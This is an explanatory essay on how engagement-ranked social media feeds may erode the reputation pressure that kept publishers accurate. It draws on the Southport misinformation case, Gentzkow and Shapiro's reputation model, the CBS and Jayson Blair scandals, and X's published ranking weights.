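# How engagement-ranked feeds may weaken the reputation checks on publishers

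## What editors did and what ranked feeds do instead

For most of the twentieth century, anyone who wanted to put news before a large audience had to get past an editor. Newspapers and broadcasters practised gatekeeping, which means they decided item by item what reached their audience. Social media companies also have too much material to show it all, and they mostly handle this with ranked feeds. In a ranked feed, software selects and orders posts for each user, mostly by predicted engagement, which covers measurable user actions such as clicks, likes, replies, reposts and viewing time. Critics argue that this change weakened a check on publishers. A newspaper that printed falsehoods risked its reputation, and with it its readers and income, while a post in a feed may spread widely whatever the record of the account behind it.

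### One false name, two routes

On 29 July 2024 an attacker killed three girls at a children's dance event in Southport, a town in north-west England. Within hours a false name for the 17-year-old suspect was circulating online, along with the false claim that he was a Muslim asylum seeker.

How newspapers alone would have handled the name that day can only be inferred from newsrooms' stated rules and British law. A reporter who saw the name on X, formerly Twitter, might have wanted to use it. Newsweek's *Policies and Standards* set out a typical procedure: reporters check names and other facts with witnesses, officials and similar sources, and editors review every story before publication. Merseyside Police would not have confirmed the name. A lawyer would also have objected, because the press may not name a minor accused of a crime while the case is running. *Social media, misinformation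 and harmful algorithms*, a report by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (2025), lists two statutes that limited what anyone could publish about the suspect, one from 1933 on children and one from 1981 on contempt of court. If the name had still got through, the editor laying out the front page could have dropped it. If the newspaper had published it, it would have owed its readers a correction. Under a Washington Post memo published by Poynter (2013), a journalism institute, staff must fix the online story and append a note on what the earlier version got wrong.

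These are promises. The Washington Post says a newspaper's first mission is to "tell the truth as nearly as the truth may be ascertained", but newspapers have often fallen short of that.

The name actually spread in fewer steps. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism, traced it two days later in *From rumours to riots* (2024). An X user shared a screenshot of a LinkedIn post in which a man who claimed to be a parent of two children at the scene called the attacker a "migrant". The X user added the name and claimed that the attacker had arrived by boat the year before and was on the "MI6 watch list". A copy editor would normally catch that last error, because MI5 handles domestic terrorism. Channel3 Now, a small site that presented itself as a news outlet, then published the name in an article. ABC News' *Online misinformation is fueling tensions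 over the Southport stabbing attack* lists it among the first outlets to do so. Larger accounts cited the article, including one with 2.8 million followers. By three o'clock the next afternoon, more than 18,000 accounts had mentioned the name on X over 30,000 times.

The platforms' software helped spread the false name. X showed it under "Trending in the UK". Police said the name was false around midday on 30 July, but TikTok offered it as a suggested search about nine hours later. Rioters attacked the Southport mosque that evening. According to Amnesty International (2025), X's ranking model favours posts likely to start a conversation, whatever they contain, and appears to have no way of assessing harm until enough users report a post. The committee cites an estimate that false or unfounded claims about the attacker received 155 million impressions on X up to 9 August. An impression is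 one display of a post on a screen, so the figure doesn't measure how many people saw or believed the claims.

Channel3 Now had little reputation to lose. Regent (2026) reported in *False information spread following Southport stabbings made by AI for profit* that the Alan Turing Institute found the site's owners had set it up to make money. ISD noted that self-described "breaking news" accounts, some of which earn money on X, seem to face no consequences when their claims turn out to be false.

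One case cannot prove the whole argument, and this one has other possible explanations. A second parliamentary committee blamed the shortage of official information for leaving a vacuum. Many of the people who spread the name were already hostile to Muslims and migrants, and they could repost it to their followers without ranking. A witness from the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants asked MPs whether anyone would blame the pigeons if pigeons had carried the message. The question is fair, but a ranked feed also selects which messages to show to a large audience, which a carrier pigeon does not do.

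### What the gatekeepers were selecting for

The word "gatekeeper" comes from the psychologist Kurt Lewin. During the Second World War, he studied how food got from shops and gardens to American dinner tables, and found that one person, usually the wife, controlled what came into the household. In his last article, he extended the idea to news, which also travels through channels with gates.

*The "Gatekeeper"* (White, 1964; first published in 1950) studied a newspaper editor whom David Manning White called "Mr. Gates". Mr. Gates chose the national and international stories for a morning paper in the American Midwest with a circulation of about 30,000. For a week in February 1949, he kept every news agency dispatch he rejected and spent up to two hours after each shift writing his reasons on them. He received roughly 12,000 column inches of copy and used 1,297, about a tenth.

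By White's count, Mr. Gates rejected 910 items because of space, timing, distance or a better version of the same story. He rejected the other 423 because he judged that they did not deserve reporting, with reasons such as "He's too Red", "Don't care for suicides" and "B.S.". White concluded that the selection of news was highly subjective. He also found that Mr. Gates consistently avoided sensationalism, unlike a feed that favours whatever gets a reaction.

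But White's list includes no plain note that a story was false or unchecked. The closest entries are "B.S." and "propaganda." Stories reached Mr. Gates after passing through reporters, rewrite men and bureau chiefs, and he presumably relied on them to get the facts right. Walter Gieber, who studied 16 Wisconsin wire editors in 1956, found that they were passive and made no truly critical examination of what the agencies sent.

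Gatekeeping alone does little to guarantee accuracy, because an editor can spend decades choosing material by taste. The argument about ranked feeds depends on the editorial reputation check, which is the pressure on a publisher to be accurate because it loses trust, audience and income when its errors are exposed. If that pressure was already weak before ranked feeds, the feeds had less of it to destroy.

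### From followed accounts to predicted engagement

Social media adopted this kind of ranking gradually. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes three successive designs. At first, users saw posts from the accounts they had chosen to follow, much as a subscriber gets a newspaper. Then Facebook and Twitter added buttons for reposting, which let a post spread from one person's followers to another's. In the third design, software predicts what each user will engage with and picks posts accordingly, whether or not the user follows the account.

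The older arrangement survives as the chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. It usually includes whatever those accounts repost, so viral falsehoods can spread there too.

Facebook introduced its News Feed in 2006. By 2010 it was ordering posts with a formula that put newer posts roughly first but favoured people the user had recently interacted with and types of post, such as photos, that engineers expected to do well. Machine learning soon replaced the formula. Until 2012, YouTube recommended videos by the likelihood of a click, which filled the site with clickbait thumbnails. It then switched to expected watch time. In 2016, Twitter introduced a ranked feed and Instagram dropped its chronological one. Instagram reported that users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, so the order strongly affected which posts they saw. ByteDance launched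 TikTok the same year, with predicted engagement as the core of the product.

TikTok's design does the most to weaken the role of reputation. In its pure form, Narayanan explains, an account's follower count doesn't affect how a post performs. The software finds an audience for each post separately, and considering the creator's past posts could only interfere with that. A publisher with a century of careful reporting would start with no advantage over an account created last week.

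No platform works quite like that, as Narayanan stresses, because the network of followers always has some influence. Reputation might also affect the feed through users' behaviour. Someone who trusts the BBC may click on BBC posts more often, and the software will pick that up. But the software is recording engagement, and whether that tracks accuracy depends on whether readers notice who published what and learn when a story was wrong.

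Readers also now choose individual articles rather than whole newspapers. A print publisher knew its total circulation but not which stories had sold the paper. *News Consumption in the Digital Age*, a review of the economic research by Capozza, Haaland and colleagues (2026), explains that an online outlet can measure the response to each article almost immediately. It can also earn advertising revenue from each article.

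### Where people get news now

The Reuters Institute (2026), a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, surveyed almost 100,000 people online in 48 markets for its *Digital News Report 2026*. In the previous week, 54% had used social media or video networks for news, compared with about 50% each for television and news organisations' own sites and apps. Social and video networks have become the most widely used source across the full survey, but they had still not overtaken television in the nine markets covered since 2013. Countries also differ widely, with weekly use of social media for news at 40% in the UK and 69% in Peru.

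In the United States, 53% of adults got news from social media at least occasionally in 2025, and 7% turned to print, according to surveys cited by Capozza and colleagues. Surveys rely on memory, but a study by Aridor, Dekel and colleagues (2025), described in the same review, measured news exposure directly from smartphone data during the 2024 US election. News apps accounted for less than 1% of that exposure, and social media accounted for over 30 times as much as the apps. The median participant saw election-related terms for only 21 seconds a day.

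None of this shows that people have stopped reading established publishers. The Reuters Institute notes in an analysis of online news video that some of what people watch on social platforms comes from newspapers and public broadcasters, though its data cannot show how much. A BBC clip on TikTok has been approved by a BBC editor, but the BBC no longer controls who sees it there or what comes before and after it.

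### The argument under examination

Set out in steps, the case against ranked feeds runs like this:

1. Newspapers and broadcasters decided item by item what would reach a large audience.
2. When their errors came to light they could lose trust, audience and income, so they had a reason to check.
3. In a ranked feed, reach depends mostly on predicted engagement, which is no measure of accuracy.
4. Users of a feed often fail to notice who published a story, and a later correction may never reach them.
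5. Targeted advertising is advertising bought to reach particular users, chosen from data about them, wherever they are. It lets money follow the user and not the publication, so an unreliable page can earn from the same reader as a reliable one.
6. Publishers therefore have less reason to be accurate and more reason to produce whatever the feed rewards.

The steps can fail separately. If readers do keep track of sources, for instance, the third could be true and the conclusion still wrong.

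Benjamin Laufer and Helen Nissenbaum (2023) make a broader case in *Algorithmic Displacement of Social Trust*, another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They start with "social processes", their term for sets of rules, norms and institutions that serve some end. Election procedures, for example, are meant to establish who won, and peer review, trials and a newsroom's sourcing rules are meant to establish what is true. A process is sound if it generally achieves its end.

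Their example is a voter who believes that Donald Trump won the 2020 election because Trump said so on Twitter and the tweets in her feed agreed. They grant that Twitter's ranking is also a process, but its purpose is to hold users' attention for advertisers. The posts it promotes may well be true, but only by accident. Whether this matters depends on what people use the ranking for. Ranking by votes, as on Reddit, works well for finding memes but badly for learning the risks of a vaccine.

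Amplification here means the extra reach a ranking system gives a post compared with a stated baseline, such as a chronological feed. Laufer and Nissenbaum use the word more loosely, for any systematic expansion of reach, because they worry that a baseline makes the older choices behind it look neutral. They argue that amplification does harm chiefly by pushing aside processes that people had good reason to trust. They see false and hateful posts as a symptom of this, so companies that delete such posts without changing the ranking will keep having to delete new ones.

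That last claim can be tested, because if ranking causes the harm, changing it should reduce the harm. The claim about displacement is harder to test, and the essay supports it with reasons and examples, not measurements. In Southport, the police issued their denial and the law on naming minors stayed in force, but neither had much effect on what X and TikTok showed people. Displacement in this sense means that the older processes lose control over how far content spreads, which can happen even while newsrooms and courts carry on as before. Laufer and Nissenbaum explicitly reject a return to an older order that privileges "exclusive elites", and Mr. Gates's notes illustrate the problems with that order.

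### The people still involved

Laufer and Nissenbaum describe ranked feeds as a patchwork of automated systems and human decisions, in which people play a large part. Engineers and managers choose which user actions count as engagement, and at Facebook they also set the weight of each kind of action by hand. But these rules apply to all posts at once, and nobody applying them reads a particular story and asks whether it is true.

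Moderators do look at particular posts, usually after they are public. Facebook flagged over 3 million posts a day for possible removal and got an estimated 300,000 of them wrong, according to a 2020 count from New York University's Stern School of Business that Laufer and Nissenbaum cite. The companies told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that staff worked around the clock during the 2024 riots. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removed 24,000 posts under its rules on violence and incitement. It also demoted posts that fact-checkers had marked as misleading, lowering them in the ranking without removing them. TikTok had more than 100 people in a command centre and said it removed the false name from its suggested searches on the evening it appeared.

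Feeds remove editors only in the fairly narrow sense that no person has to judge an item before it goes out to a wide audience. An editor who doubted the Southport name could have held it until the police called back, but TikTok's moderators could only withdraw it after TikTok had already suggested it to people.

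## How reputation held publishers to account, and where it failed

An editor who holds a story until the police call back may lose it to a rival, so waiting makes commercial sense only if a false report would hurt the newspaper later. American courts do little to punish newspapers for false reports. Shleifer (2015), in *Matthew Gentzkow, Winner of the 2014 Clark Medal*, notes that Supreme Court rulings left almost no chance of winning a libel suit against a newspaper. Most of the pressure to be accurate therefore has to come from readers, who are badly placed to apply it.

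### Judging the publisher instead of the story

A newspaper reader may never learn whether a report was true, whereas a diner can judge a restaurant by the end of the meal. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) opens with three accounts of a 2003 battle involving American troops in the Iraqi city of Samarra. Fox News reported that the troops had killed at least 54 Iraqis. The New York Times put the number at "as many as 54" and added that Iraqis disputed it. Al Jazeera reported that the only bodies at the local hospital were those of civilians, including a child. Readers in the United States could not go to Samarra to check these accounts.

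Readers can remember how often each outlet has been right before. Gentzkow and Shapiro argue that publishers know this and spend money to get their stories right. The president of NBC News estimated in 2001 that covering the war in Afghanistan would cost each American network about $1 million a week, a tenth of its total spending. Networks would be unlikely to spend that much if their viewers didn't care about the facts.

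On many subjects, nobody ever settles whether the reports were right, so readers have little record to judge a publisher by and fall back on what they already believe. If a newspaper reports that scientists have achieved cold fusion, a reader who thinks this nearly impossible will conclude that the newspaper has poor information. That conclusion is rational even if the reader has no preference for agreeable news. In a 2002 survey that Gentzkow and Shapiro use, nearly 30% of Americans who called themselves conservative said they could believe all or most of what Fox News reported, compared with less than 15% of liberals. For National Public Radio, the figures were less than 20% of conservatives and more than 35% of liberals. The results would look much the same if people simply liked hearing that they were right, so the survey can't show which explanation is correct.

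### A model of reputation

Gentzkow and Shapiro turn this reasoning into a mathematical model. A news story answers a question that has two possible answers, and readers start with a "prior", the probability θ they assign to one of those answers being true.

A share λ of publishers is high quality. These publishers always discover the truth and report it. The rest are "normal". Their evidence points to the right answer with probability π, and they may report either answer, whatever their evidence shows. Each publisher knows its type, but readers don't.

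In the model, readers want only the truth and publishers want only money. After a report is published, readers learn with probability μ whether it was true. If they do, they revise their estimate of how likely the publisher is to be high quality, and the publisher's future income rises with that estimate.

### A worked example

Suppose readers think there is a 70% chance that their town's mayor is honest (θ = 0.7). Three in ten publishers are high quality (λ = 0.3), and a normal publisher's evidence is right 80% of the time (π = 0.8). Readers also expect every publisher to report what its evidence shows.

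Now picture 1,000 publishers, each in a town like this one. Of the 300 high-quality publishers, 210 report that the mayor is honest, because 70% of the mayors are. A normal publisher calls the mayor honest in two situations. He may be honest and the evidence right, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, or he may be a crook and the evidence wrong, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Together that makes 0.62, or 434 of the 700 normal publishers. So 644 publishers call the mayor honest and 210 of them are high quality, which is 33%. The other estimates work the same way:

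| What the reader knows | High-quality publishers | Normal publishers | Estimate that the publisher is high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| It called the mayor honest; no verification | 210 | 434 | 210 / 644 = 0.33 |
| It called the mayor a crook; no verification | 90 | 266 | 90 / 356 = 0.25 |
| Its report turned out to be correct | 300 | 560 | 300 / 860 = 0.35 |
| Its report turned out to be wrong | 0 | 140 | 0 / 140 = 0 |

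The reader's estimate starts at 0.30. An unverified report that fits what the reader already believes raises it to 0.33, and one that contradicts it lowers it to 0.25. Even one of the best publishers therefore loses standing when it correctly reports that a mayor is crooked to a reader who believed otherwise, unless the truth comes out.

Suppose a reporter at a normal publisher finds evidence that the mayor took a bribe, and the publisher, like its readers, was previously 70% confident that he was honest. In 1,000 such towns, 300 mayors are crooks, and the evidence correctly points to 240 of them. It also wrongly points to 140 of the 700 honest mayors. The publisher should therefore put the probability that the mayor is a crook at 240 / 380, or 63%.

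If the truth is certain to come out, a publisher that reports the bribe has a 63% chance of being right and earning a reputation of 0.35. Its reputation is zero if it is wrong, so its expected reputation is about 0.22. Calling the mayor honest gives it only a 37% chance of the same reputation, for an expected value of about 0.13. Reporting the bribe, the honest choice, therefore gives it an expected reputation 0.092 higher, calculated before rounding.

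If the truth never comes out, reporting the bribe leaves the publisher with 0.25 and calling the mayor honest leaves it with 0.33. Reporting honestly now leaves the publisher worse off by 0.073.

Let the publisher value reputation in proportion, so that twice the reputation is worth twice as much. Honesty then pays if

μ × 0.092 > (1 − μ) × 0.073,

which means that μ must exceed 0.073 / (0.092 + 0.073), or about 44%. With a smaller chance of later verification, the publisher does better by telling readers what they already think.

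The threshold depends heavily on the inputs. If the publisher had started with no view of the mayor, it would need only a 26% chance of verification. If the publisher and its readers had both been 60% confident in him instead of 70%, the threshold would be about 18%. Reporting an unwelcome truth therefore damages a publisher's reputation most when readers are most confident in their existing view.

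Below the threshold, normal publishers don't suppress every unwelcome finding, because readers would catch on. If they all called every mayor honest, any publisher that called one a crook would have to be high quality, and it would pay to switch. Gentzkow and Shapiro work out where this settles. With no chance of verification, a normal publisher reverses its unwelcome evidence with probability

(2θ − 1)(1 − π) / [θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π] = 0.08 / 0.38,

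or about 21%. It then calls the mayor honest in exactly 70% of towns, as a high-quality publisher does, and the report no longer tells readers anything about who published it.

Readers know that some publishers distort the news out of concern for their reputation, and they value the news less because of it. When high-quality publishers are rare, a normal publisher would earn more if somebody could force it to be honest. *Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014), a survey of the theory, stresses that such distortion is unusual. Rational readers who want more information will usually get at worst a one-sided selection of facts, because outright distortion makes the product less useful to them. The exception is when publishers worry about their reputation and cannot commit in advance to telling the truth.

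### Verification and competition

The example shows the model's main result, that distortion shrinks as later verification becomes more likely and disappears once it is likely enough. Gentzkow and Shapiro's evidence comes from subjects where people soon learn the truth. For example, when weather forecasters give a 20% chance of rain, it rains about 20% of the time. But people also make plans around the weather, which could keep forecasters honest for a different reason.

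American football is a better test, since people feel strongly about it and little depends on the forecast. From 1994 to 2000 the sports editors of The New York Times predicted the winners of professional games. Relative to the betting odds, they picked the New York Giants more often than average and the New York Jets less often. A newspaper trying to please local fans would have favoured both teams.

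Stock analysts give more optimistic forecasts for companies with volatile earnings, where a bad forecast is harder to detect. Terence Lim, who documented this, thought analysts were flattering companies to get private information from them. Gentzkow and Shapiro suggest reputation could explain the pattern instead. The evidence fits both explanations, and none of it concerns politics or crime, where newspapers face the most temptation.

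Their other main result is that competitors can supply the verification. A rival that checks a story and finds it false will say so to protect its own name, and the more independent rivals there are, the more likely a given reader is to see the correction. If one company owns all the outlets and they share a reputation, each confirms what the others reported, so adding outlets has no effect.

To test this, they used recordings from 74 local television stations in 58 American cities and their surrounding areas during the last month of the 2000 presidential campaign. They measured how unequally the stations divided speaking time between George W. Bush and Al Gore. Inequality was lower by about a third of a standard deviation for each additional station with local news, and the pattern held after adjusting for region, population and income. The number of stations alone accounted for only about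 8% of the variation between areas. Equal time is also a poor measure of accuracy, because a station could divide time equally and still air false claims from both candidates.

In 2004 CBS obtained photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, but held them back for two weeks because the top US general had asked it to. It broadcast them after learning that Seymour Hersh was preparing the same story for The New Yorker.

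More recent theory makes competition look less reliable. Panova (2025), in *Media market structure and confirmatory news*, compares a market with one outlet to a market with two. When two outlets contradict each other and the truth never emerges, the one that agreed with readers' prior beliefs takes the whole audience. A single outlet can survive an unwelcome report if readers weren't too sure of their beliefs beforehand. Competition can therefore make pandering worse on controversial questions that are unlikely to get a clear answer, with politics as Panova's main example. On other questions, competition leaves news quality the same or better. The result comes from a model, without data on how often real newspapers are in that position, but it covers many of the subjects where people most want an independent press.

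### The CBS documents

On 8 September 2004, eight weeks before a presidential election, the CBS programme *60 Minutes Wednesday* ran a story about President Bush's service in the Texas Air National Guard in the early 1970s. It used four documents that appeared to come from his late commander, Jerry Killian. They suggested that Bush had disobeyed an order to take a physical exam.

Critics online soon argued that the pages looked as if they had been made on a modern computer. According to CBS News' *A Look Back At The Controversy*, The Washington Post reported the doubts on its front page two days after the broadcast. That evening the CBS anchor, Dan Rather, told viewers that much of the criticism came from "partisan political operatives". CBS defended the story for 12 days, stopping after Bill Burkett, the former Guard officer who had supplied the documents, admitted that he had lied about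 how he got them. Rather then apologised on air.

CBS asked a former US attorney general and a former head of the Associated Press to investigate its story about George W. Bush's National Guard service. CBS News' *CBS Ousts 4 For Bush Guard Story* reports their finding that the programme rushed the story to air three days after getting some of the documents, partly out of "myopic zeal" to be first. On 10 September the president of CBS News had ordered a review of the experts' opinions on the documents, but nobody carried it out. The investigators stopped short of calling the documents forgeries and could not conclude that politics had driven the story. CBS fired the story's producer and asked three executives to resign.

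Shapiro took the affair as support for the theory. "If everything was owned by CBS, we might not have seen this response," he said in Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle*. Rivals exposed the error, but fear of rivals had also helped cause it, and concern for its reputation made CBS stubborn when it should have made it careful. Columbia Journalism Review's *All the News That's Fit to Spin* (2005) describes a news division that became its own public relations department. A publisher that expects to lose its standing once an error is confirmed has good reason to fight the confirmation, an incentive the model leaves out.

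The known penalties fell on employees. They show how much CBS feared for its credibility, but not how many viewers or advertisers it stood to lose.

### Jayson Blair at The New York Times

The New York Times had gone through a worse scandal the year before. Jayson Blair, a 27-year-old reporter, resigned on 1 May 2003, five days after the editor of a Texas newspaper challenged one of his stories, according to RFE/RL (2003), a broadcaster funded by the US government. PBS (2003) reported that he had filed at least three dozen plagiarised or fabricated stories since October 2002. Blair often claimed to be in Maryland, Texas or West Virginia when he was somewhere else. According to Fox News' *New York Times Reporter Committed Journalistic Fraud*, he worked by laptop and mobile phone, so editors didn't know where he was, and he took details of places he had never visited from photographs in the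 newspaper's databases.

Some of Jayson Blair's superiors at the New York Times had known for years that he was unreliable. EBSCO's *New York Times Reporter Jayson Blair Is Exposed as a Fraud* reports that his work needed more corrections than a beginner's usually does. The paper promoted him to staff reporter in January 2001 over the objections of Jonathan Landman, the city news editor. In a 2002 memo, Landman urged the paper to "stop Jayson from writing for the Times" immediately. Blair received a warning and took leave. By December he was the lead reporter on the Washington sniper shootings, one of the biggest stories in the country. Nobody had told the national editor about his record, according to Newswatch's *The Jayson Blair Affair* (2003).

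The newspaper reacted strongly once the fraud was exposed. On 11 May it published a 7,239-word front-page account that called the affair "a low point in the 152-year history of the newspaper" (quoted in iMediaEthics' *Jayson Blair .com*). Its two most senior editors stepped down about a month later. The Times then created the post of public editor, an in-house critic who deals with readers' complaints (PBS, 2005). A retired chief executive of Tupperware, quoted by Gentzkow and Shapiro, thought the editors had no choice, because any company must sell the credibility of its product and a media company "has nothing else to sell". The journalist Seth Mnookin argues that the Times's report on Blair helped to set the standard for how newspapers should respond to fraud by their staff. USA Today soon had to follow that standard, when its foreign correspondent Jack Kelley resigned in January 2004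 after the newspaper found that he had fabricated material too.

The Times cared about its reputation, and at least one of its editors, Landman, had correctly identified Blair as a threat to it. Blair kept writing because Landman had no authority outside his own department. The Los Angeles Times' *New York Times to Add Ombudsman to Its Staff* reports that a committee appointed by the New York Times blamed "a climate of isolation, intimidation, favoritism and unrelenting pressure".

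### Four conditions

Taken together, the model and the two scandals suggest that the editorial reputation check works only under four conditions:

1. Readers know who published the story. In the model, every reader revises an opinion of a particular publisher. Someone who cannot say where a story came from has nobody to blame for it.
2. Errors come to light. This is the chance of later verification, which had to exceed 44% in the example. For both CBS and the Times, the exposure began with outsiders.
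3. Lost trust costs the publisher audience and income. Gentzkow and Shapiro assume this, and the resignations suggest that executives believed it.
4. Someone in the firm can stop a story. In the model a publisher is a single decision-maker, so the question never arises. At the Times, the editor who wanted to stop Blair could not.

A printed newspaper easily met the condition that readers know the publisher, since its name was on the front page. How well newspapers met the other conditions always varied. A local paper with no rival had little to fear from exposure, and readers who distrusted it might still have bought it if it was the only place to find cinema times and death notices.

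### When readers rewarded the wrong thing

Even when all four conditions hold, the check can produce bad journalism, because readers punish what they believe to be wrong.

In 1938 the anti-lynching campaigner Jessie Daniel Ames wrote that newspaper editors in the American South unanimously opposed mob violence as individuals, but in print reflected the views of the people "upon whose goodwill their papers depend for revenue". Gentzkow and Shapiro, who quote her, add that Southern editorials of the period almost universally condoned lynching. Ames may have been generous about the editors' private opinions, which nobody could check. If she was right, the editors acted as a reputation-minded publisher does in the model, and more verification would not have stopped them, because later facts cannot disprove a moral judgement that excuses murder. Black Southerners were most at risk, but their goodwill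 mattered little to these newspapers' income.

Milder pandering is common. In a later study, which Shleifer summarises, Gentzkow and Shapiro compared the language of American daily newspapers with that of politicians in Congress. In 2005, Democrats tended to speak of the "war in Iraq" and Republicans of the "war on terror". Readers' politics explained much of a newspaper's choice of words. After accounting for readers, the researchers found that the owner's identity made no difference. Readers therefore do influence what newspapers print, as the reputation argument requires, but they pull coverage towards what they already believe.

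Economists disagree about why publishers slant news towards their readers' beliefs. Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer proposed that readers enjoy having their beliefs confirmed and will accept some inaccuracy in exchange. In their account, competition doesn't stop pandering, because rival newspapers slant their reporting towards different groups of readers. In Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro's model, readers want the truth but can still divide in the same way, with each group trusting the outlet that leans towards it. But Gentzkow and Shapiro also find that a publisher with equal numbers of readers on both sides will report honestly, since any report that pleases one half offends the other.

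Exposing errors also does little about selection. Gentzkow and colleagues distinguish distortion (misreporting or hiding what a publisher knows) from filtering (choosing which facts to pass on when there isn't room for all of them). They think filtering accounts for much of the slant in real news. In the Samarra reports, only Fox News mentioned eight captured Iraqis and only Al Jazeera mentioned the bodies at the hospital. If both details were true, neither outlet had made an error for a rival to expose, but their audiences still came away with very different impressions of the battle.

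Other readers may not have cared much about accuracy. In the 1890s William Randolph Hearst's New York Journal and Joseph Pulitzer's New York World ran exaggerated and sometimes invented stories, and each sold hundreds of thousands of copies a day. Somebody who buys a newspaper for a thrilling murder story loses little if the reporter made up the details. Competition did not stop the two papers from inventing stories, even though they were rivals in the country's largest city. More hopefully, Gentzkow and Shapiro note that newspapers independent of the political parties spread faster in larger American cities, perhaps because they faced more competition there.

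## How a feed ranks posts

A ranked feed scores every post separately, whereas Hearst and Pulitzer sold each murder story as part of a whole newspaper. X is the only major social network that has published parts of its ranking code (Çelebi, 2026, *Researchers label recent X algorithm release as a redacted version*), so outsiders can describe its system in more detail than any other network's.

### From 1,500 posts to one number

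The company first released its code in March 2023. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes how that version put together the "For You" feed, which users see when they open the app.

The software first gathered about 1,500 candidate posts for the user. Roughly half came from accounts the user followed, and the rest came from other accounts, found by systems that looked for communities and connections the user had something in common with. A simple statistical model, the Light Ranker, then removed the least promising candidates.

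The remaining posts went to the Heavy Ranker, a neural network that took in several thousand pieces of information about the user, the author, the post and past engagement. For each post it estimated the probability that this particular user would reply, repost, like, open the author's profile, watch the video or react negatively. The last step turned these estimates into a single score:

S = Σ w·p

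Here p is the predicted probability of an action, w is the weight X gives to that action, and Σ is the sum over all the actions. In 2023 a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5, so a predicted reply counted as much as 27 predicted likes.

The probabilities are forecasts that X can check against what users later do. The weights, such as 13.5 for a reply, express the company's judgement of how much each action should count, so no data can show that they are correct. They also change often. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, repeated an early reading of the code that valued a reply at 27 reposts. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, Narayanan noted that the company had already updated the file once since the release, which may explain why the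 two figures differ.

Other platforms appear to rank posts in much the same way. Narayanan's longer essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes the score Facebook adopted in 2018 as a weighted average of likes, other reactions, reshares and comments. TikTok seems to combine likes, comments and playing time, and to give a lot of credit to videos that people watch to the end.

### What X published in 2026

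X released a new version on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). It replaced the Heavy Ranker with a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, which X adapted from its Grok model. In notes to the code, updated in May, X (2026) wrote that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most rules of thumb. The transformer learns what to show from each user's history of likes, replies and shares. The final step is still a weighted sum, and the notes list 15 predicted actions that go into it.

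Some researchers called the January code a redacted version that gave little insight into how the system operated. In August, X published much more of it, including the weights, as Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reported from TechCrunch. Social Media Today listed the main ones, which a Business Insider reporter had found in the code:

| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
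|---|---|
| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Reply, quote or share by private message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31 |
| Marking the post "not interested" | −43 |
| Muting the author | −59 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The reply weight had fallen from 13.5 to 5, while reposts and likes counted for as much as before.

### A careful report and a false one

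Suppose the posts being ranked for a user include a careful report on a council budget and a false, sensational post about the mayor. The ranking model predicts that the report will start more discussion and that the false post will get far more likes and reposts. The rates below are invented, and the scores count only discussion, likes and reposts.

| | Careful report | False post |
|---|---|---|
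| Predicted reply rate | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Predicted repost rate | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Predicted like rate | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Score with 2023 weights | 0.270 + 0.010 + 0.025 = 0.305 | 0.135 + 0.100 + 0.125 = 0.360 |
| Score with 2026 weights | 0.100 + 0.010 + 0.025 = 0.135 | 0.050 + 0.100 + 0.125 = 0.275 |

The false post ranks first with both sets of weights. Its score is 18% higher than the careful report's with the 2023 weights and twice as high with the 2026 weights. The gap grows because the careful report depended on replies for most of its points.

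The careful report would rank first if X gave a reply a weight above 19. At 27, the figure in the early reading of the code, it would score 0.575 and the other post 0.495. An engineer could therefore reverse the order of the two posts by changing one number, for reasons unrelated to which post was true.

Negative actions could also reverse the ranking. With the 2026 weights, the false post leads by 0.140 and a report subtracts 234 points, so the lead disappears if the model predicts that just 6 in 10,000 users like this one will report the post. But the model predicts this separately for each user. Someone who dislikes the mayor is unlikely to report the story, so the post will keep its high score in that person's feed.

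### Where a publisher's name comes in

A publisher's identity can affect the ranking at several points. Following the BBC adds its posts to a user's candidates, and blocking or muting it removes them. The Heavy Ranker's inputs included information about authors, and the 2026 system looks up an author's username and verification status before it scores a post. A newspaper whose posts a user trusts and often likes can score higher as a result, and so can a site known for outrageous stories. X also lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author, so even a favourite publisher can't easily fill the feed.

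The score has no term for accuracy. All 15 predictions in X's notes are about what the user will do, such as liking a post, watching a video or muting an author. Separate filters remove spam, violence and gore, but a false story that breaks no rule keeps its score.

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, a publisher caught in an error loses standing with every reader who hears of it. In a ranked feed, it loses reach only if those readers stop engaging with its posts. Angry readers may instead reply to point out the error, which counts as engagement. If the ranking model then predicts more replies to the publisher's next story, that story gets a higher score.

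Outsiders also find it harder now to see whether X favours particular sources. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, by the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that earlier code revealed a preference for posts by Elon Musk, X's owner. In the new system, any such preference would be in the trained model, where nobody can find it by reading the code.

### What low-quality sources gain from the formula

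Li and Gao searched 40 million posts about the 2024 American election for the example's pattern of few replies and many quick reactions. They classified posts by the outlets linked in them, using published lists of unreliable sites and their own list of mainstream outlets. Only about 2% of the posts had a link they could classify this way.

The researchers then compared posts with the same total engagement, which included likes, replies, reposts and quote posts (reposts with a comment added). Posts linking to low-quality sources averaged 1.6 replies and 3.7 reposts, while those linking to high-quality sources averaged 2.1 replies and 3.2 reposts. Both groups averaged about eight likes. When likes are excluded, replies made up 33.0% of the engagement with low-quality sources and 46.4% of the engagement with high-quality ones.

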